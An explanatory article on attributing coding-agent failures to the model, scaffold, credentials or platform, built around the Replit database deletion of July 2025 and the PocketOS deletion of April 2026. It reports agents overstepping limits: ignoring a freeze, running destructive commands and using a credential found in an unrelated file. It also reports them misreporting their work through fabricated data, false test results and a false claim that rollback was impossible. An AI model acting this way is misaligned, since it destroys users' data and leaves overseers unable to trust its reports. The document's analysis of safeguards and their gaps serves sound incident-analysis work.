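# Attributing AI coding agent failures to the model, the scaffold or granted permissions

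## What are the model, the scaffold and the permissions of a coding agent?

An AI coding agent is software that does programming work in response to requests in ordinary language. It reads files, writes code, runs commands and takes in the results, often for many steps before a person checks on it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model combined with scaffolding software that gives the model tools for acting.

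Through those tools, an agent's mistakes can affect real systems. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's live database, and users of other agents have since reported similar losses. Several parties build and configure the things that had to go wrong for such an event to happen, so "the AI did it" describes it poorly.

The model is the trained language model, which takes in text and produces text, including proposals for the next action. The scaffold, also called the harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the commands, and may or may not perform safety checks. The platform is the outside service on which a command takes effect, such as a cloud host or a database provider. Permissions are the actions the agent can technically carry out with the accounts and keys it can reach.

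### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company sells theatre tickets online, and its customers table has filled up with test accounts. An engineer asks a coding agent to "tidy up the customers table". The engineer controls this first step, and the request is already ambiguous, since "tidy" could mean removing the test accounts, renaming some columns or starting the table afresh.

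The scaffold then builds the prompt, the full text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's sentence comes last, after a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, the list of available tools, general instructions that ship with Codex, a description of the limits on file and network access, any standing instructions from the user's settings and other sources, and a note of the current folder. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, with system messages ranked highest and the user's lower. The model developer, the agent vendor, the engineer's colleagues and the engineer may all have written part of the prompt.

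Next the scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The model runs nothing itself. In the ticket company's case, the model might request a command that deletes the customers table and rebuilds it empty. Through training, the model developer has the most influence over how often a model makes requests like that. Codex works with any model service that implements the same interface, Bolin notes, so the scaffold and the model can come from different companies.

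*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts errors at this step into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The paper uses these terms to label visible behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind behind it. The model may have missed output showing that the table held real customers (observation), taken "tidy" to mean "empty" (understanding), chosen a rebuild when a narrow deletion would have been enough (decision-making), or identified the right rows but written the command badly (execution). Any of these errors could have left the table empty.

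The scaffold can check the command before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first runs hooks, which are small programs that can inspect a requested call and block it. It then applies deny rules and ask rules. Anyone building on the software can also supply a function that decides whether to allow the remaining calls. The agent vendor builds these checks, and administrators, project teams and individual users can configure them or leave them unconfigured.

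Some tool calls also bypass a checkpoint that looks comprehensive. Codex's sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex always requires approval for a destructive call to one of these outside tools if the tool is labeled destructive. This rule doesn't apply if the tool's author omitted the label.

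A command that gets through still needs a credential, which is a key, token or role that proves to the platform that the request is authorised. The user's organisation normally issues credentials and decides what each one gives access to, though an individual may leave one in a file. The credential can matter more than the command. On Replit's service, the workspace where the agent builds an app and the published app both find their database through a setting with the same name, but Replit gives the setting a different value in each place, so someone who read only the command could not tell which database it would affect. Vendors can also take credentials away. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

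The platform receives the request and carries it out. Unless the credential marks its holder as an agent, the request looks like any other from that account. The platform provider decides whether a deletion needs a second confirmation, whether it takes effect immediately, and whether anyone can reverse it.

Finally, the scaffold adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Information can also be lost when the scaffold returns results. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold does not pass on every error message. Long sessions add another risk because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it grows past a threshold. After that, the model sees a warning typed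 hours earlier only in whatever form the shorter version preserves.

One company often holds several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic each develop models and sell the scaffold around them. Replit is both agent vendor and platform provider, because it sells an agent and hosts the databases the agent works on. A founder working alone is both the user and the user's organisation.

### Instructions and enforced restrictions

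The engineer might have added "do not touch the live database" to the prompt. Such an instruction makes the bad command less likely, and a good model will follow it nearly all the time, but nothing stops the command if the model produces it anyway. An enforced restriction is a limit in software outside the model. If the agent's only credential is a read-only role, the database rejects the deletion regardless of the prompt.

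Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation, where permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in the prompt or the project's standing instructions file affects what the model attempts, but not what the scaffold allows.

The same limit often exists both as text in the prompt and as an enforced restriction, so the two are easy to confuse. Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt, and the operating system separately enforces the sandbox. An investigator who found the description in a log would know what the model received, but would have to check the configuration to find out whether the sandbox was on.

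Enforced restrictions also differ in how much they cover. A deny rule in Claude Code can remove a whole tool from the model's options or block commands whose text matches a pattern. A pattern may not match the same program invoked in a different form, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It directs users to the sandbox for a limit that does not depend on how the command is written. A read-only database role is broader in one respect, because the platform enforces it on every route that uses that credential.

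### Permissions and intended access

An agent's permissions are what it can do, which may differ from what the person or organisation meant it to be able to do (its intended access). The ticket company may have meant its agent to work only on test data, but if a key to the live database sits in a folder the agent can read, its permissions include deleting live data, even if nobody decided to allow that.

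An agent can also give someone else more access than they requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing and the model chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. This is Anthropic's own account, from a post promoting that check, but the mistake is an ordinary one that human administrators also make, because the broad role already exists and is certain to work, while the narrow one takes effort to define.

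Security engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. NIST lists it among the established practices that organisations have begun applying to agents. Without it, accounts tend to end up with more access than anyone intended, and an agent that tries many ways to finish a task is more likely than a person to find the extra access.

### Production, its copies and backups

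Software teams usually keep more than one version of a system. Production is the live version and holds the data that customers use. Development is a working copy where breakage does little harm, and staging is a closer copy of production where teams test a change before release. Environment separation means that work on a development or staging copy cannot reach production. Giving the environments different labels does not separate them if the credential in the development folder also opens the production database.

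Replit, for example, says that each published app currently has a development database, which the agent can edit, and a production database, which the agent cannot modify. The company also says that the agent can inspect production data for most apps through a read-only copy, and that a person can test a release on a temporary, isolated copy of production.

When the user publishes, changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production, by design, so that improvements can reach customers. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The documentation warns that a user who renames a column, for example while tidying the database, has to confirm the rename on that screen or lose the column's data.

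A backup is an earlier copy of the data, for use when everything above has failed. It helps only if it is recent, someone can restore it, and whatever destroyed the original could not also reach the copy. Platforms may add a grace period. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, during which its support staff can recover it. Restoring deleted rows or tables in a database that still exists is a separate procedure.

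### Approval prompts

At an approval prompt, the scaffold shows a person the proposed action and waits for an answer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt displays the command and a short description. The user can accept once, refuse, or in many cases accept and waive future prompts for similar commands. Claude Code saves a waiver for a shell command as a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository, so a waiver granted months earlier can be the reason no prompt appeared.

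An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. If the user misreads a command and approves it, the prompt gives no protection.

How often people misread permission prompts is hard to measure, and the main figures come from a company with a product to promote. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could reflect inattention or, as the company acknowledges, that most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their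 own to lose, so people guarding a real business may well do better, but the low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

Anthropic used these results to justify having a second model review actions in place of the user. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode unless an administrator or the user has chosen otherwise. In the same experiment, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Codex offers a similar reviewer but sends approval requests to the user by default. When an account of an accident describes an action as "approved", the approver may therefore have been the user or a model that the vendor chose and tuned.

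### The same command, three endings

If the ticket company's agent has a read-only database role, the database returns an error instead of deleting the customers table and rebuilding it empty. The scaffold passes the error to the model, and the engineer may never notice the attempt. An approval prompt also leaves the table untouched if the engineer reads it and refuses.

If the credential opens only the development copy, some invented customers disappear and the engineer spends ten minutes reloading them. That is a nuisance.

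If the credential instead gives full rights to production, and the prompt is switched off or approved unread, the agent's clean-up can delete the customer list. If last night's backup is stored where the credential can't reach it, the company loses a day's sign-ups. If the same credential can delete the only backup, and the clean-up deletes that too, the company may have no record of who holds tickets for Saturday.

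The model made the same error each time. Whether that makes it "the cause" depends on what the word means, but the repair clearly depends on which layers failed. The model's developer can train it against reckless deletions, which helps every customer a little. Only the ticket company can narrow its own credential. The platform would have to add a grace period for deletions, and the scaffold's vendor would have to build the missing check. Ezell and colleagues give this as a reason to sort the contributing factors, since different parties can correct different factors. If a company blames the model and switches to another one but leaves the production key in the folder, it changes the odds of another bad command but not what that command can reach.

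## What happened when Replit's agent deleted a production database?

Jason Lemkin invests in software companies and runs SaaStr, which holds events for software founders. He is not a programmer. In July 2025 he tried to build a commercial app on Replit purely by telling its agent what he wanted, a practice known as vibe coding, and posted about it on X almost every day. On the ninth day he found that the app's database was empty.

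Nearly all the public evidence comes from those posts, the screenshots of the agent's replies that Lemkin attached, and the answers of Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. Most press reports repeat the same material. Lemkin's company later published a fuller account, an undated article on the SaaStr website. It uses "our" for the lost database in some places and "his" in others, so he may not have written all of it. Both men had something at stake, since Lemkin was an angry customer with a large following and Masad was defending a product. No outside investigator appears to have checked either account.

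### The first eight days

Lemkin started on 10 July, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a security company's blog article with a timeline based on the posts. The first days went well. In a 12 July blog post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin described building a prototype in a few hours and pushing an app to production "all in one seamless flow". It was seamless partly because Replit did not give the live app its own database.

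The first problems came on 13 July, five days before the widely reported deletion. The app stopped working, and the agent added invented people to the same database and overwrote it "without asking". On 15 July Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect his progress. On 16 July the agent's output stated that some test results came from values written into the code, when the test should have used real data.

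TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* labels the next day Day 8. Lemkin posted that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting a unit test's result (a unit test is a small automated check on one part of a program). Gizmodo numbers the days differently and puts the deletion on Day 8, but it describes the same post, which Lemkin wrote on Friday 18 July.

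### The freeze and the deletion

By 17 July Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody is supposed to change the code. Replit had no switch to enforce a freeze, so this one was only an instruction. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a project file contained standing directives for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Fortune describes the freeze as "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems", which makes it sound like a software setting.

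Lemkin worked past midnight into 18 July and found the database empty. In his first post about it, he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it since his last session. He wrote that he had noticed because a batch-processing job failed and he pushed the agent to explain why (Athrappully, 2025, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). In the screenshots, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty, that it had then run a database command without permission, and that the command had destroyed all the production data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that remark is doubtful evidence.

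Nearly every report gives the loss as records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Those figures also come from the agent's output, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The SaaStr article repeats them without mentioning an independent count.

If the database already looked empty when the agent queried it, the screenshots don't establish whether the records were still there. The query may have failed to find them, in which case the agent's command destroyed them. Or an earlier step that nobody has described may have deleted them, in which case the agent ran its command on an empty database. The SaaStr article gives the first version, in which the empty query results set off the destructive command. This version is more likely because the agent said so directly in its output, but that output is the only evidence for it, and the overwrite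 on 13 July makes an earlier loss hard to dismiss.

According to heise, Lemkin said the deleted data were real but the app was a demo, and he put his own loss at about 100 hours of work. The Stack, a technology news site, called "production" a grand term for a quickly built pet project. Still, the deleted database was the one behind the published app, and the same design would have exposed a business with paying customers in the same way.

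### The false claim about rollback

When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Both statements were false. On 19 July Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work".

The rollback feature was about two months old. Neon, whose database service Replit used at the time, describes how it works in a post promoting the launch in May 2025. Replit saves the state of the database along with the code at each checkpoint, and Neon keeps a history of changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. When a user rolls back, Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database as it stood at the chosen moment, then replaces the current database with that branch. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide told users a rollback reverts database changes as well as code.

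A customer who believed the agent for more than about a week might have lost the data permanently, because the history would have expired. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and lost a day.

Accounts differ on who recovered the records. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it manually. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the opening of a Fast Company exclusive, according to which Replit recovered them. Both may describe the same event, since a user can start a rollback that Replit's software then carries out. None of these accounts gives the number of records recovered. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, refers to "permanent data loss", but that text is AI-generated and Lemkin's post contradicts it.

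Masad said the agent gave the false answer because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports. Replit also attributed the answer to hallucination, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. Both explanations can be true, since a model with no documentation to consult can still confidently give a false answer about a feature. The Stack faulted Lemkin for not reading the guide himself. That's partly fair, but Replit advertised the product to people with no coding skills, who would naturally ask the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

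### Two details that reports tell differently

In many retellings, the agent invented about 4,000 people to hide the deletion. SFist and the OECD entry both describe fabricated data as part of a cover-up. An unsigned article on a site called Audience Intelligence goes further, saying the 4,000 fake profiles replaced the real ones.

The earliest sources suggest that the fake data came before the deletion and was a separate problem. Rebholz's timeline has the agent adding fake people on 13 July, and on 17 July Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data. The Register lists the 4,000-record database among "other errors" that Lemkin described in a LinkedIn video. Also, if the agent had replaced the deleted records with fake people, the database would not have looked empty on 18 July.

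Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion, but his example was a false report that unit tests had passed. Later writers probably merged that complaint with the one about invented people. The agent began inventing people before the deletion, but it is unclear when it created the 4,000-record batch, because The Register gives the number without a date.

The second dispute is over what Lemkin meant when he said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". In The Register, the quotation comes straafter the mention of the 4,000 fictional people, so "this" seems to mean inventing data. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, links a similar quotation to code changes that Lemkin had not requested. The SaaStr article links the eleven warnings to unauthorised code changes during the freeze. That article probably reflects Lemkin's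 own view best, but it is also the latest of the three, and the short quotations don't settle what he meant by "this".

Lemkin did not warn the agent eleven times against deleting a database in any of these versions. The evidence that the agent broke a rule is the directive in the project file, which covered every kind of change, so the number of warnings matters less than the headlines suggest.

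### What each layer contributed

The model requested an action that the directive forbade. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it "seconds after" he had posted that freezes were impossible to enforce. The repetition shows that a written freeze was unreliable in this set-up, but not why. The agent could cite the directive afterwards, so it had access to the text at that point. But after more than a week of long sessions, the scaffold may not have included the directive in the prompt when the model requested the command.

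The scaffold could not enforce a freeze. It also had no mode that let a user discuss plans with the agent while preventing it from changing the project, and it did not give the model Replit's rollback documentation. Replit had built other barriers. A summary of one of its earlier posts by Plushcap, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of company blogs, describes operating-system sandboxing to stop the agent from accidentally erasing key files. That protection evidently did not cover the database that held Lemkin's data.

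The agent could reach live data because development and production used one database. In a company post, the opening of which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces, Replit said that until then its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data". According to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a later Replit post explains that apps shared one database because this made changes simpler, though it risked problems when users deployed their apps.

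Lemkin did not know the databases were shared. The SaaStr article concedes that this may have been his own fault, saying "we never thought" the preview and development databases would be the same one. When people asked why he had let the agent access the production database, he answered, "I didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission". JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a security company's repost of a news article, quotes this reply. The agent's permissions went well beyond its intended access because of the product's default design, not because Lemkin had left a powerful key where the agent could find it.

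### Masad's reply and the fixes

Masad responded publicly on 20 July and confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He said he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, offered a refund, and promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. He also announced several changes to the product.

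| Fault | Replit's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Development and live use shared one database | Separate databases, in beta for new apps from 21 July 2025 | Existing apps had to wait for Replit to migrate them |
| A freeze existed only as an instruction | No enforced freeze; Masad offered a planning mode instead | The agent can still make changes outside that mode |
| Users could not plan without risking changes | Plan mode, in release notes dated 5 September 2025 | It helps only when the user selects it |
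| The agent lacked the rollback documentation | Better access to documentation before it answers, by 29 July | The model can still misread or ignore what it finds |
| Lemkin did not know that rollback covered his data | Masad pointed to the existing one-click restore and promised improvements | A user still has to know the feature exists |
| The model ignored an instruction | No announced change to the model | The tendency itself |

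The July dates in the table come from Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). Masad also said that staging environments were on the way.

Database separation addresses the deletion most directly and, according to the SaaStr article, would have prevented the loss entirely. Masad said his team had begun the rollout over the weekend, and the beta announcement came the day after his post. Some of the work was probably under way before Lemkin lost anything, since such work usually takes longer than a weekend and he had written on 19 July that Replit "says 'improvements are coming soon'".

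The separation of development and production databases took longer to reach existing apps. In a forum thread titled *Development Database*, a user reported that their app's only database was now labeled "Development" even though it still held live data from real users. Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far and that migration would follow. Under the older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026.

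The answer to the freeze problem is weaker. Replit (2025) introduced Plan mode as a place to ask questions and draw up a list of tasks, which the agent would then carry out in build mode. According to Replit's *Plan Mode* documentation, users can plan there without changing the app's code or data. Lemkin wanted to keep talking to the agent during his freeze, and Plan mode would have let him. It would not have let him lock the project while the agent kept working on something else. According to the SaaStr article, a planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

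Replit's quick repair is good evidence that a barrier was missing and that Replit could build one. It is very little evidence about why the model requested the command, since separate databases would have protected production data from the same command whichever model issued it. The lack of a model fix doesn't suggest that the model behaved well either, because Replit could change its own databases and scaffold within days, but the models behind its agent came from another company, if press reports are right.

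### The model's name and the missing trace

The reports that identify the model all name Anthropic's Claude 4 family but differ on the details. JikGuard's repost says "Claude 4". The Stack names a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while heise writes that Lemkin was "apparently" using Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 by then, for reasons of cost and performance. None cites confirmation from Replit. A Claude 4 model is plausible, though, because the newsletter writer Poyar described Replit that summer as the largest user of Anthropic's models on Google Cloud, measured by the amount of text processed.

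Confirming the model family would only partly answer the question. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit had introduced a setting on 1 July that let users use a more powerful model for individual requests. A project could therefore switch models from hour to hour, and the model that answered Lemkin's angry questions may not have been the one that requested the deletion.

A trace would settle this, but neither side seems to have published one. Lemkin posted screenshots of selected replies, and The Stack noted that he had not shared his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad's promised postmortem does not appear to have been published either, though it may have been done privately. Plushcap lists seven posts on Replit's blog for July 2025, and the one that discusses Lemkin's case, dated 29 July, is about new safety features. Lemkin was evidently satisfied enough to stay with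 Replit. He greeted the fixes with "Mega improvements - love it!", and SaaStr later described him presenting at Replit on the ten or more production apps he had built through vibe coding. His early, angry posts are useful because he wrote them before he had any such relationship to protect.

Without the trace, people outside Replit can't rerun the session with a different model or a working code freeze to see whether the deletion recurs. They also can't check whether the directive was in the prompt, whether the empty result came from the database or from a fault in the tool that queried it, or whether Lemkin's records were already gone when the agent ran its command.

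## What failed when an agent used a credential that nobody meant to give it?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and customer-management software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. The agent reached it with a key it found in a file, unlike Replit's agent, which could reach live data because Replit had designed its product that way.

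The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. By then he had contacted lawyers, and the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave Railway's version four days after the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post that also promotes Railway's safer products. Railway could see which request had reached its servers, but it probably depended on Crane for what the agent had been working on. Futurism called Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it drew on the agent's written "confession". No outside investigator appears to have checked either version.

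### From a staging task to a production volume

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which he doesn't describe further. The model chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage. The agent needed a credential to do that, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held PocketOS's production data, and deleting it also deleted its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

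Abdelwahab and Crane agree that nobody had asked for a deletion. Deleting storage is also a drastic response to a login problem. Looking for another key is less strange, since developers often try a different one when a login fails. But a developer would usually know what the second key was for, and neither account suggests that the agent checked.

It is unclear how a staging task led the agent to delete a production volume. Railway lets customers separate environments, and Abdelwahab says this stops an action in one from affecting another. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the volume's identifier. If PocketOS's staging set-up pointed at the production volume, PocketOS had also failed to keep its environments separate. If the agent picked the volume from a list it could see only because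 of the token, the access that the token gave is enough to explain the mistake.

### What Cursor did not stop

Crane says the agent had instructions to avoid this kind of action in both Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules, and that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". The one system rule he quotes, as the agent repeated it, forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover a deletion request to a cloud host, though the request clearly went against its intent. The rule was also only an instruction, and Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

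Cursor also advertised something closer to an enforced restriction. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" tool calls that might destroy production environments. He doesn't say whether he had configured them, or whether Cursor asked for approval before running commands. A Tom's Hardware commenter guessed that users like Crane let everything run automatically.

Responsibility for the scaffold's part in the failure depends on these missing details. If PocketOS had switched off approval prompts, the company had removed a check that Cursor offered. If a guardrail was on and missed the request, the fault was Cursor's. A guardrail that matches the text of commands might well have missed it, because a deletion sent as a web request can look much like any other web request.

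Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In one from December 2025, he says, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug" in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. He doesn't claim that Plan Mode was on during the staging task, so the bug doesn't explain this deletion.

Cursor or Anthropic could have settled some of this. ABC News asked both for comment, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and its article of 30 April records no reply from either. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) likewise found no statement from them. (Leib also calls Cursor Railway's product, which is wrong and would make one company responsible for both the scaffold and the platform.)

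Crane said less about the model than the headlines suggest. He called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure", a list that leaves out PocketOS, and promised to write separately about the model's share. He stressed that he had paid for the best model available. That answers the objection that he should have bought a better one, but it doesn't show how often the model would do the same thing again.

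### A token made for managing domains

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, but it could also delete storage anywhere in his account. He wrote that Railway did not warn him of this when he created the token, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full administrative power.

The claim about every token is too strong. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already listed three types of token and warned that those not tied to a team could reach all of a user's resources. By the time of the deletion, according to Abdelwahab, customers could choose a token for the whole account, one workspace, or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS had the broadest kind. "The right scope existed," Abdelwahab wrote, though he conceded that Railway's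 token-creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Whether Crane could have created a suitably narrow token depends on the job. A token limited to staging should not have worked on production, but Crane wanted to manage domains for his company's services, and the domains that customers use normally belong to production. Railway's *Public API*, in a copy from November 2026, sorts the tokens that customers create by how much of an account they cover, and lists none limited to one kind of operation. So Crane seems to be right that he couldn't have made a token that only managed domains. A project token for production would have been far narrower than the one he had, but it might still have been able to delete the production volume. This is uncertain because a forum user called pascal had found that some requests made with project tokens were refused, even within the tokens'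 own project.

Other customers found the choice confusing too. When Railway (2026) introduced a new login method for outside apps in January 2026, it said users had previously had to create a token and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". In the Railway forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao learned from a reply that the job needed an account token, and admitted not knowing that workspace tokens were a separate kind. A user whose narrow token fails for no obvious reason will probably choose the broad one next time.

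PocketOS was responsible for where it kept the token. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. But even a token that really was limited to domains would have deserved more care, since anyone who held it could have cut customers off from the service.

### A deletion with no delay

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. In August 2025, its *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that customers would have 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with a click. It didn't mention that deletions sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately.

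For eight months, deletions through Railway's API skipped the undo period that the dashboard provided. Abdelwahab confirms that an API deletion took effect immediately and that Railway offered no way to undo it, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. A reply on Railway's behalf to the forum user sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, gives the same explanation.

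Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called "a legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. "Legacy" suggests a leftover that hardly anyone uses, but Abdelwahab, who also uses the word, says customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request at once. He says the agent "skipped past" Railway's safeguards, but it is more exact to say that Railway had not put the safeguard on this route.

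Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a reply to an email or a text message. That would have worked here, but it would also have broken every script that deletes old storage overnight, when nobody is there to reply. Delaying the deletion lets those scripts run and still gives a person two days to notice a mistake.

The backups failed too because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. He quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway had published that sentence by February 2026, in a list of caveats about a feature it described as still under development. In the forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, another customer, tlonny, had already worried about accidentally wiping the production volume and losing the backups with it.

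Abdelwahab's account differs slightly. He says the deletion spread from the volume to its backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which implies that they still existed, but he doesn't say where Railway physically stored them. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore from them that day because it couldn't see them. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups", whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Crane evidently didn't know about these, and his post suggests that nobody at Railway told him about them in the first 30 hours.

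### How much data came back, and when

Railway says it recovered all of the data roughly two days after the deletion. Many articles report otherwise because they rely on Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery.

When Crane wrote his account on the Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. People were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the records from the three months since the backup as permanently lost. The AI-generated text of OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention any recovery.

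Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware reproduces an announcement dated 27 April, but time zones would explain the difference. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back "with all their data". Nobody has published a count of records, but Crane, who had openly criticized other parts of the incident, thanked Railway and mentioned no missing data.

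Crane said that Cooper got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out about the deletion, and Cooper told ABC News that it took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane. Neither counted from the deletion itself. The 30 hours in many headlines is the time between the deletion and Crane's post, so the OECD entry is wrong to give it as the length of the outage.

Crane's two statements about Cooper don't fit together well. In the Saturday post he wrote that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes, and that Cooper had replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The next day he praised Cooper for acting "the moment he found out". Perhaps Cooper hadn't understood on Friday that a customer had lost its live database. Either way, Railway could have restored the data much sooner, and a customer whose post got fewer views than Crane's 6.8 million might have waited even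 longer.

### Whether anyone gave the agent this access

Much of the public reaction blamed Crane. The French news site Numerama's headline quoted a critic who thought the founder was entirely to blame (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Jacobs wrote that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". When people on social media told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (ACS, *Gone in 9 seconds*).

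The critics have a reasonable argument. Railway's servers received a valid token and, as Abdelwahab says, handled the request as they would one from a person or a script. Crane had created that token with account-wide permissions and left it where the agent could read it. Reading files is most of what a coding agent does, so anyone who runs one should expect it to come across anything it can access.

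This shows that PocketOS exposed the access, but not that it granted it, because granting access means intending someone to have it. Crane made the token for his own work on domains, and the agent's task was in staging. If all available access counted as granted, no organisation could ever give an agent more access than it intended, and there would be no excess access for the principle of least privilege to correct.

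Railway relies on the same distinction. Abdelwahab says the token had "more access than the work required", which makes sense only if the work sets a limit that the token doesn't. In October 2026, an attacker used one of Railway's internal credentials, which gave more access than its engineers had intended. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) called the attacker's access unauthorized in *Incident Report*.

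So the agent's permissions let it delete production data, although nobody meant to give it that access. Crane's reply to his critics is accurate about the intended access but doesn't mention what the permissions allowed.

The critics' claim that he should have known better is stronger for the token's reach and the backups than for the deleted volumes. Railway had published warnings about the first two, and a company that keeps other firms' bookings should read such warnings. But a customer who read Railway's announcement about deleted volumes would have expected to have 48 hours to undo the mistake.

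### Why "permissions" is not a sufficient answer

Restricting the token's permissions was one of several ways to prevent this loss. A token without access to production storage would have prevented it, whatever the model requested. The model could also have prevented it by reporting the mismatch and asking what to do. Refusing an approval prompt would have been enough as well, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion that afternoon.

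The category "permissions" also covers decisions by two companies. Railway decided what kinds of token to offer and how clearly to label them, and PocketOS picked one and stored it. If an investigator records only "excessive permissions", PocketOS may delete that token, but other Railway customers could still make the same choice on the same screen.

PocketOS can't retrain Claude, so it makes sense for PocketOS to assume that every model will eventually make a bad request and to look for the missing barrier. This approach is less useful to Anthropic, which can change how the model behaves. A forgotten token is mostly harmless as long as nobody looks for it, but an agent that responds to a failed login by searching for other credentials makes every forgotten token more dangerous, including those at companies that don't use Railway.

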